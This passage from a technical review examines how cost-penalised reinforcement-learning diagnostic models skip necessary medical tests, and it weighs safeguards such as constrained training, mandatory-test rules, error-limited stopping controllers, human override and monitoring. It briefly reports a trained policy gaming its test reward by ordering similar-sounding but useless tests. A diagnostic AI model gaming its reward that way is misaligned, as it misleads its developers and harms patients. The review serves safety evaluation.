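The trained model clearly chose better tests, but the first three ratings cover only the tests it ordered. A policy that ordered one appropriate, safe test and then stopped would get a perfect score on all three. The safety rating barely changed, even though accuracy on these cases rose from 44% to 66% by the clinician's own assessment.

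To detect skipped tests, the rater has to judge information completeness, meaning whether the policy gathered enough information to justify its diagnosis. The rater should do this before learning the true diagnosis, to avoid judging in hindsight. It also helps to ask the rater which tests are missing, since developers can't tell from a general score of four out of five what to correct.

Physicians' ratings are evidence about a cost penalty only if the physicians compare versions of the same policy trained with and without it. The physicians who rated Peng and colleagues' system did not make that comparison.

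A language model could rate far more work-ups than a physician can. In *MedAction*, GPT-4o agreed with a clinician 91% of the time, but this agreement appears to be about whether the diagnosis was correct, so it probably doesn't tell us whether a language model can reliably notice a missing test. The study also used only one clinician, so it can't show how much physicians would disagree with each other.

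### Supplying the skipped result

A more direct check is to wait until the policy stops ordering tests, give it the result of a test it skipped, and ask for the diagnosis again. Researchers then count how many diagnoses change from wrong to right and how many change from right to wrong.

Suppose 200 patients with chest pain have an intermediate first troponin value, and the policy stops without ordering the second test in 50 of them. When researchers supply the second result, three of the 50 diagnoses change from wrong to right, one changes from right to wrong, and the other 46 do not change in correctness. The policy omits a necessary test in 25% of the 200 patients, and the result would have corrected the diagnosis in 6% of those omissions. The other 47 omissions are still errors under the guideline.

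None of the studies discussed so far reports this check in full. Wu and Rus came closest when they made their program continue through all 12 tests. They report the error rate at each stage but not how many diagnoses went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The net improvement after the first test was three patients, but many more diagnoses could have changed. Most of the first requests returned no result, so only about 123 of the 367 patients received any new information at that stage.

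Ma and colleagues counted changes in both directions between selected and full evidence. However, their full evidence included two irrelevant items, and they gave the model all of it rather than just one skipped test.

Giving the diagnosing model a skipped test's result can show whether the test would have changed the diagnosis, but only if the result was recorded. Language models sometimes change their answer when asked the same question twice, so researchers should also repeat the question without the new result and count how many diagnoses change. If the model can't interpret the result, its diagnosis won't improve even when the test was essential, so a physician or a stronger model should read the same information.

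Researchers should also let the policy order more tests after they supply the result. For example, a positive D-dimer test matters mainly because it leads to a CT scan.

The training method of Peng and colleagues plays out alternatives to an action, which is most of what a check for skipped tests requires. Researchers could complete the check by setting the cost weights to zero and applying the method wherever the policy stops, including where it gives stopping a high probability.

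### Measures to report together

Five measures cover most of the gaps described above. Researchers should report them for policies trained with and without the cost penalty, and for each major patient group.

| Measure | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Share of patients who missed at least one necessary test | It counts omissions even when the patient turned out to be healthy |
| Sensitivity for each dangerous disease, with the number of patients | Average accuracy barely changes when a policy misses a rare disease |
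| Error mass, selective error and deferral rate | A system can improve one of these by deferring more patients or deciding more of them |
| Diagnoses corrected and spoiled by supplying a skipped result | It shows which omissions affected the diagnosis |
| Average cost, and incremental cost over the next cheaper policy | Cost per correct diagnosis rewards a policy for ordering nothing |

The first measure takes the most work because someone has to decide which tests were necessary. If physicians can review only a few hundred work-ups, a random sample will contain few patients with dangerous diseases. It is better to review patients for whom the penalised version ordered fewer tests than the unpenalised one, starting with those whose final diagnosis was wrong. Physicians can also review a smaller random sample to estimate the overall rate of skipped necessary tests.

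## Safeguards in training, at the stopping decision and in clinical use

If a policy skips necessary tests, its developers can change how they train it, restrict when it may stop testing, or have clinicians check its decisions. Researchers have tried several of these safeguards on simulated patients and old records. None of the experiments below measured whether a safeguard restores tests that a cost penalty had removed, so the evidence for these safeguards is indirect.

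### Limits that adjust their own penalty

With an ordinary penalty, the designer sets an exchange rate between money and correct diagnoses and accepts however many missed cases result. With a constrained objective, the designer instead sets the acceptable number of missed cases, and the training algorithm adjusts the exchange rate to try to meet it.

The exchange rate takes the form of a multiplier, which is a penalty weight that changes during training:

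$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - \varepsilon)\right)$$

C is the measured rate being limited, ε is the limit and η is a step size. If the limit on missed cases is 2% and η is 10, the multiplier rises by 0.3 at every update while the policy misses 5%, so the policy loses more reward for each miss. When the policy misses only 1%, the multiplier falls by 0.1 per update.

This addresses under-ordering that comes from badly chosen weights, provided that the limit covers harm to patients. A limit on spending alone does the opposite. Its multiplier is simply the weight on test costs, and it rises until the policy is cheap enough, whichever tests have to go. (Cheng and colleagues' matching of doctors' order volumes was a limit on the number of tests, and it too left open which patients got them.)

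Chen and colleagues tried constrained training on their general-practice benchmark, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. They set a limit of $100 on the average test cost per consultation and a limit of zero on wrong choices between treating and referring. Of the 485 patients in the test set, 201 needed a referral.

| Training | Diagnostic accuracy (%) | Missed referrals (%) | Treatable patients not treated (%) | Average test cost |
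|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | 89.6 | 21.1 | $445 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 48.5 | 83.6 | 28.5 | $438 |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2 | 82.1 | 26.1 | $435 |

Constrained training did better than ordinary GRPO in every column, but the difference in missed referrals is about three patients out of 201, which could easily be chance. The model still missed 165 of the 201 referrals, which Chen and colleagues call far from clinically acceptable.

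We can learn even less about under-ordering from the experiment. The trained model spent more than four times its $100 limit, so the limit never forced it to give up many tests. The paper doesn't explain the overspending. The cost multiplier started at zero and should have kept rising for as long as the model overspent, so perhaps training was too short or the step size too small. The safety limit doesn't count skipped tests either, so a policy that referred the right patients without testing anyone would satisfy both limits.

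### The cap on the safety multiplier

Chen and colleagues cap the safety multiplier at 6 because a larger one would destabilise training. They acknowledge that, with this cap, the method can't guarantee that the policy respects the safety limit.

The cap on the multiplier matters because the safety limit is zero. Every wrong decision raises the multiplier and nothing can lower it, so with enough training it reaches 6 and stays there. The safety constraint is then an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight. A limit that the policy could meet, such as 5% of missed referrals, would let the multiplier settle at whatever value was needed.

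Constrained GRPO still differs from the ordinary kind in one useful way. It standardises the reward and each cost separately within a group of runs, and only then combines them:

$$A = Z_{\text{reward}} - \lambda_{\text{safety}}\,Z_{\text{safety}} - \lambda_{\text{cost}}\,Z_{\text{cost}}$$

Each Z is the distance from the group's mean in standard deviations. In ordinary GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the penalty weight. Here the multipliers come after the division, so they keep their effect.

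The earlier example of a disease that affects 2% of patients shows what this changes. Two of the four runs in each group order the perfect test, and two call the patient healthy. If the patient is healthy, all four runs are right and only the cost term differs, which pushes against testing with strength λ_cost. If the patient is sick, the reward and safety terms both push towards testing. Averaged over all patients, training favours the test when

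$$\lambda_{\text{cost}} < 0.02\,(1 + \lambda_{\text{safety}})$$

With the safety multiplier at 6, the cost multiplier can rise to 0.14 before training turns against the test. Without a safety term, it can rise only to 0.02. For a disease that affects one patient in a thousand, even a safety multiplier of 6 protects the test only up to 0.007, so a cap on the multiplier also limits how rare a disease the method can protect. (This is a derivation, and it assumes that the safety term counts missed diseases, which the one used by Chen and colleagues does not.)

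### Limits on averages

A policy can meet limits on average cost and error rate while giving some patients no work-up. For example, a hospital might allow an average test cost of $100 per patient and an error rate of 5%. Of 1,000 patients with chest pain, 30 have a tear in the aorta. The policy spends $125 on each of 800 patients and nothing on the other 200. It misses all 30 tears but makes no other errors. Its average cost is $100 and its error rate is 3%, so it meets both limits.

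The obvious remedy is a separate limit for each dangerous disease, or a limit on the share of patients who miss a necessary test. Someone must then define which diseases are dangerous or which tests are necessary. Separate limits also leave little data for each disease. If 2% of patients have a disease and each training update uses 24 patients, about 62% of updates include nobody with the disease and so provide no data for adjusting its multiplier. Developers could add more cases to the training set, but this would make the disease look more common than it is.

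### Paying for tests that help the diagnosis

A reward can also credit useful tests directly, as in the reinforcement learning experiment in *MedAction*, which does not penalize the price of tests. The researchers added the experiment to the paper after publication, so it was not peer reviewed. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, first by imitation and then by GRPO, on 2,896 simulated patients built from case reports. The policy has eight turns and can order at most one test in each.

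Because paying for overlap with the tests in the case report would reward mere coverage of the report, they pay for a listed test only if it doesn't lead the policy away from the true diagnosis. To measure this, they use a knowledge graph, a network of linked medical concepts, and count the steps between the policy's leading diagnosis and the true one. They do this before and after each result. If the distance grows, the test earns nothing. The test reward is

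$$R_{\text{test}} = \frac{\text{listed tests ordered that did not increase the distance}}{\text{all tests that were ordered, listed or both}}$$

A test still earns credit if the distance stays the same. Otherwise, a policy that had the right diagnosis early could earn nothing from confirming it, or might keep switching diagnoses to show progress. This also lets tests that rule something out earn credit, since a normal result often leaves the leading diagnosis unchanged.

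However, the credit depends on hindsight. Suppose a patient's chest pain comes from a strained muscle, and the policy suspects this from the start. A D-dimer test comes back falsely positive, so a lung clot becomes the leading diagnosis. The distance grows and the test earns nothing, although it may have been the right one to order. The CT scan that then excludes the clot can earn credit. Tests with many false positives will often lose credit this way, even when doctors need them because they rarely miss a disease.

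### Why the test credit has a cap

The full reward is

$$R = R_{\text{diag}} + \min(R_{\text{test}},\,0.4) - 0.02\,P_{\text{rep}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

where R_diag is 1 for a correct diagnosis, P_rep measures repeated tests and R_format pays for readable output. The cap of 0.4 keeps the credit for tests from outweighing the diagnosis. Without it, a policy that ordered every listed test and then gave the wrong diagnosis could earn as much as one that diagnosed correctly with no credited tests.

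The cap also limits how many tests earn credit. If a report lists five tests, two credited orders (2/5, or 0.4) are enough to reach the cap. A third test then raises the reward only if it improves the diagnosis. A reward like this can keep a policy from ordering nothing, but the policy may still skip the last necessary test in a long work-up.

With no test reward, the trained model was right in 69% of the MedR-Bench cases and 64% of the rare-disease cases. With a reward for plain overlap, it reached 75% and 73%, and with the distance-based reward, 77% and 73%. Rewarding tests clearly helped, but the choice between the two rewards made little difference to accuracy. With the distance-based reward, the leading diagnosis moved further from the truth after 4.6% of tests, down from 15.2%, but this drop is less impressive than it sounds because the model was rewarded for exactly this.

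With the extra testing, the fully trained model spent an estimated $1,011 per patient on 100 rare-disease cases, compared with $841 before any training, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 70%. Both changes include the effect of the imitation phase, so we can't tell how much of either comes from the test reward.

This credit can offset the cost penalty if it is large enough. In the earlier example of the $400 test, testing everyone scores 0.96 and testing nobody scores 0.98, so any credit above 0.02 would make testing the better choice. But the credit doesn't depend on how dangerous the disease is. The policy gets as much credit for a cholesterol panel that appears in the report as for a second troponin test, and none for a necessary test that the doctors forgot.

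The same experiments revealed two problems in designing such a reward. When the researchers gave partial credit for tests that resembled the listed ones, the policy learned to order similar-sounding tests that didn't help. The policy also tended to order the same few common panels regardless of a patient's symptoms, until the researchers added a small bonus for varied choices. This bonus addresses failed learning, in which a policy stops trying a test before it has learned to use it.

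### Charging for tests only after a correct diagnosis

Another option is to multiply the reward for a correct diagnosis by a cost factor, as researchers have done for the length of language models' answers. The cost of tests then counts only when the final diagnosis is right:

$$R = \mathbf{1}(\hat{d} = d^{*})\left(1 - \lambda \sum_t c(a_t)\right)$$

Giving up cheaply on a hard patient then earns nothing.

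Suppose the policy would diagnose a patient correctly 30% of the time without a certain test and 50% of the time with it, and the test carries a penalty of 0.25. If the reward subtracts the penalty in every case, stopping scores 0.30 and testing scores 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the policy skips the test. If the reward subtracts the penalty only when the diagnosis is correct, testing scores 0.50 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, so the policy orders the test.

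This reward changes almost nothing for rare diseases. In the $400 example, testing nobody still scores 0.98 and testing everyone still scores 0.96, because nearly all the diagnoses are correct either way, so nearly all the tests are charged for. The reward protects patients who are hard to diagnose, who are often not the patients with a small chance of having something deadly.

A reward that deducts test costs only when the diagnosis is correct gives the policy no incentive to save money on patients it can't diagnose, so it may order test after test for them. The designer also has to keep the reward for a correct diagnosis from falling below zero, or a correct diagnosis after many tests would score worse than a wrong one. None of the medical systems described so far uses this reward. The closest is CDPR, which counts test costs only when it compares individual steps.

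### Tests that a policy may not skip

All of these rewards let the policy skip a test when skipping it increases the expected reward. A mandatory-test rule removes that option. At each turn, the benchmark of Chen and colleagues already blocks actions that make no sense yet, such as treating a patient before naming a diagnosis, and the policy chooses among the rest. A developer could use the same mechanism to block the diagnosis until the policy has ordered every test that a guideline requires, so that no penalty weight could lead it to diagnose without them.

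Ji and colleagues' policy still missed some required tests, because the only consequence of leaving one out was a loss of reward. Blocking the diagnosis until the required tests have been ordered would prevent these omissions for every rule that the program can check. Cheng and colleagues' system uses a simple rule of this type for monitoring, placing a backup order after 24 hours without a recommendation.

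The cost of requiring a second troponin test after an intermediate first result is easy to work out in advance. If 300 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have an intermediate first result, the requirement adds at most 300 tests. At the $40 per test that Chen and colleagues list, that is at most $12,000, or $12 for each of the 1,000 patients.

A rule that requires a second test after an intermediate first result can backfire, though, because it raises the expected cost of ordering the first test, in this example from $40 to $52. A policy with a cost penalty could then skip the first test, and the rule would never apply. The rule's trigger therefore has to be information the policy always receives, such as the patient's complaint of chest pain.

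If developers add the rule only after training, the policy will receive results that it may never have learned to interpret. Applying the rule during training as well exposes the policy to those results from the beginning and also protects against failed learning.

Rules can only cover what someone has written down, so they suit common presentations with clear guidelines much better than vague complaints. Doctors must be able to overrule them when a patient refuses a test or can't safely have it. Nobody seems to have compared the same penalised policy with and without mandatory tests, though the experiment would need few resources.

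### A limit on errors when testing stops

Wu and Rus leave the diagnostic program unchanged and add a separate controller that decides after each test whether the program may stop. The program is a language model trained with LA-CDM's code on data from emergency patients with abdominal pain. It names a diagnosis and proposes the next test. The controller can accept the diagnosis, let the program carry out the proposed test, or defer the case to a clinician, but it can't choose a different test.

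The controller must let the program diagnose at least 70% of all patients, and at most 25% of those patients may be misdiagnosed. Without the 70% minimum, the controller could avoid errors by deferring every patient.

It works in three stages, each with its own patients:

1. On 935 patients, a statistical model learns to predict whether the program's current diagnosis is wrong. It uses the probabilities the program gives to each disease, the money spent so far and the share of tests that returned no result, among other things.
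2. On another 165 patients, Wu and Rus compare 130 possible stopping rules. Each rule accepts the diagnosis once the predicted risk of error falls below a threshold and defers the patient if this hasn't happened after a set number of tests. They look for the cheapest rule with at most 20% errors and at least 80% of patients diagnosed, which leaves a margin for bad luck.
3. On a further 367 patients, they check whether the chosen rule meets the real requirements. They call this calibration.

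The cheapest solution was a random mix of three rules, with the controller drawing one for each patient. Under this mix, the program diagnosed 280 of the calibration patients and got 51 of them wrong. If the true error rate were 25%, the chance of seeing 51 or fewer errors would be only 0.4%. If the program's true diagnosis rate were only 70%, the chance of seeing 280 or more diagnoses would also be 0.4%. Both chances are below 5%, so the mix passes. It would still have passed the error test with up to about 57 errors in 280 diagnoses.

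If the researchers settle everything before they look at the calibration patients' data, and if future patients resemble those patients, this procedure has at most a 5% chance of approving a rule that breaks either requirement. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the error predictor is, though a poor one would make it harder to find a rule that passes.

### Results for errors, coverage and cost

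The next table shows how the stopping rules performed on a final group of 367 patients. Costs are in the benchmark's units, with a blood count at 1, a CT scan at 12 and deferring a patient at 10.

| Stopping rule | Errors among diagnosed patients (%) | Patients diagnosed (%) | Average number of tests | Average cost | Passed calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own rule | 30.8 | 100 | 1.53 | 8.14 | No |
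| Own rule, then a confidence check | 23.2 | 77.4 | 1.53 | 10.40 | No |
| Stop at a confidence threshold | 25.7 | 79.6 | 3.64 | 18.11 | No |
| Cheapest rule, ignoring errors | 20.2 | 85.0 | 0 | 1.50 | No |
| Best single rule based on predicted error | 17.5 | 80.9 | 0.87 | 6.47 | Yes |
| Random mix of three such rules | 16.9 | 78.8 | 0.68 | 5.57 | Yes |

The error predictor detected wrong diagnoses much better than the program's confidence did. It ranked a wrong diagnosis as riskier than a right one 85% of the time, compared with 72% for the program's highest probability and 55% for its stopping score, which is barely better than chance (50%).

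A rule can fail calibration without exceeding the error limit. The program's own rule with a confidence check had an error rate of 23.2% in the final group, below the 25% limit. It failed because the data from the calibration patients were compatible with a true rate of up to 30.9%, so they couldn't establish that the rule met the limit.

The rule that Wu and Rus chose by cost alone never ordered a test. It diagnosed 85% of patients from the first interview and sent the rest to a clinician.

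More surprisingly, the rules that passed also ordered fewer tests than the program did on its own. When the program is likely to be wrong, these rules mostly hand the patient to a clinician after one to three tests at most, rather than test further. That makes sense on this dataset, where most test requests return nothing and more testing eventually led to more errors. An error limit can therefore reduce wrong diagnoses without restoring any skipped tests, leaving the clinician to do the rest of the work-up.

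Whether this saves money depends on what a clinician's time costs. In the benchmark, deferring a patient costs less than one CT scan. If deferring cost more than about 22 units, the program's own rule would be cheaper than the mix.

### Why the error limit is not yet a guarantee

Wu and Rus saw the diagnoses of the calibration and final patients while developing their method, so they call the results exploratory and say that a real guarantee needs a new group of patients whose data nobody has looked at.

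The result also depended on how they happened to split the data. They repeated the design stage 20 times with different splits of the first 1,100 patients. The single rule passed 15 times and the cheaper mix only 6 times. In 5 of the 20 splits, no mix met the design targets.

In 79 of the 367 final patients, the history from the first interview already contained the name of one of the nine possible diagnoses. This makes stopping early look safer than it would be for a new patient. After Wu and Rus removed these names, the error rate of the mix rose from 16.9% to 18.4%, so the leaked names don't explain most of the result.

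The largest gap concerns individual diseases. Under the mix, the program misdiagnosed 3 of the 85 patients with appendicitis whom it diagnosed itself, but 9 of 27 with pancreatitis and 9 of 18 with diverticulitis. It was wrong about all 10 patients with nonspecific abdominal pain, which probably means that it diagnosed them with a disease they didn't have. The 25% limit held on average throughout. These groups are small, but one would expect such uneven error rates from a limit on an average.

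A 25% limit is also far looser than the 1% that emergency doctors accept for acute coronary syndrome. To pass the same test at 1%, a rule would need to make at least 299 automatic diagnoses without a mistake.

The method is most useful against overconfidence, where a policy stops because its confidence in a wrong answer is too high. It does not help if training with the reward has led the policy to propose the wrong tests, since the controller can only accept or reject the policy's proposals.

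### Choosing tests by expected information

ACTMED, which Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) introduced in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, picks the tests as well. It orders the test from which it expects to learn most about the diagnosis and stops when its confidence passes a threshold. The expected information from a test is usually written as

$$\text{gain}(a) = H_{\text{now}} - \sum_r P(r)\,H_{\text{after } r}$$

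where H measures how uncertain the diagnosis is and the sum runs over the possible results r, weighted by their probability.

This method stops testing at a confidence threshold instead of using a cost penalty, so a badly set penalty weight can't cause under-ordering, but the threshold can. A patient with a 2% risk of a deadly disease is already 98% likely to be healthy, so a rule that stops at 95% confidence stops immediately. The information measure doesn't prevent this, because it depends on how uncertain the diagnosis is and not on how dangerous a mistake would be. A perfect test provides 0.14 bits of information for this patient, compared with 1 bit for a patient who is equally likely to have either of two harmless conditions.

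A safer rule would keep testing until the probability of each dangerous disease was below its own threshold, say 1% for a heart attack. This is Pauker and Kassirer's testing threshold again, but set by doctors instead of by the reward. The rule would still need roughly accurate probabilities.

Wu and Rus left methods of this type out of their comparison because those methods choose different tests, so we have no direct comparison of the two approaches. Among the methods they did compare, stopping at a confidence threshold used five times as many tests as the mix and made more errors. This suggests that thresholds on raw confidence may work poorly, though they might work better in a system that chose better tests.

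Estimates of how informative a test will be also have to avoid using results that aren't available yet. In the stopping rule of Ma and colleagues, the system commits to a diagnosis when no remaining piece of evidence is worth its price. By their formula, the system calculates this value by giving the diagnosing model the actual evidence and measuring how much more certain the model becomes. This is possible on recorded cases, but a doctor can't read a scan before ordering it. When Ma and colleagues replaced this estimate with a cruder one based on the model's written reasons, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 60.5%, so the advantage from looking ahead was probably modest.

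The formula can also lead to under-ordering because it counts only increases in certainty. If the model is confident in a wrong diagnosis and a scan would make it less certain, the scan's value is zero, so the system may stop without ordering it for the patients who need it most.

### Human override

Ma and colleagues write that clinical use of their system would require trials on new patients, costs adjusted to the local hospital, human override, audit logs and monitoring of patient groups. They tested none of these. Chen and colleagues forbid the use of their benchmark for patient care and require clinical validation, regulatory approval and ethical review before any other high-stakes use.

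Human override is in principle the broadest safeguard, because a doctor can correct an omission whatever caused it. In practice, it works much better against unnecessary tests than against missing ones. A doctor can see and reject a recommendation for a pointless CT scan, but if the system leaves out a necessary troponin test, the doctor has to notice the omission without a prompt.

Doctors also fail to order some of the tests that these policies skip. In the hospital records that Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied, many high-risk patients hadn't even had an electrocardiogram. A policy that learned from such records would skip the same tests, and the doctor supervising it might see no reason to object.

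A system can make omissions visible by listing the tests that the policy considered and rejected, with the reason for each. A doctor who reads "Second troponin test not ordered: low expected benefit" can disagree with it. Doctors would soon stop reading a long list after every patient, so the display would have to be limited to tests for dangerous conditions.

### Logs and monitoring of patient groups

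An audit log lets reviewers find out why a policy skipped a test. Wu and Rus record every proposed test, result, predicted risk of error and decision to stop, continue or defer. For a policy trained with a cost penalty, the log should also include the version of the reward and the probability the policy gave to each test it didn't order. If the policy nearly always gives a certain test a probability close to zero, that suggests a problem in training. If it often comes close to ordering the test, a small change to the penalty may be enough. Keeping a log takes little effort, but someone has to review it for it to help prevent under-ordering.

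Monitoring means checking whether the policy misses necessary tests more often in some groups of patients than in others. It can catch problems that appear only after deployment, such as those that arise when a policy that learned patients' risks from one hospital's data is used for sicker patients at another. But it is slow. Suppose a policy normally misses a necessary test in 10% of patients, but in 20% of those over 80. A hospital would need to review roughly 90 patients over 80 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take nine months if it sees ten a month.

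In clinical use, as in old records, a skipped test leaves no result to show whether the patient needed it. A hospital could find out by giving a small random share of patients the full guideline work-up, whatever the policy recommends. With 10,000 patients and a share of 5%, 500 would get the full work-up. If 2% of patients have a dangerous disease, about ten of those 500 would have it, and the hospital could count how many of the ten the policy would have left untested.
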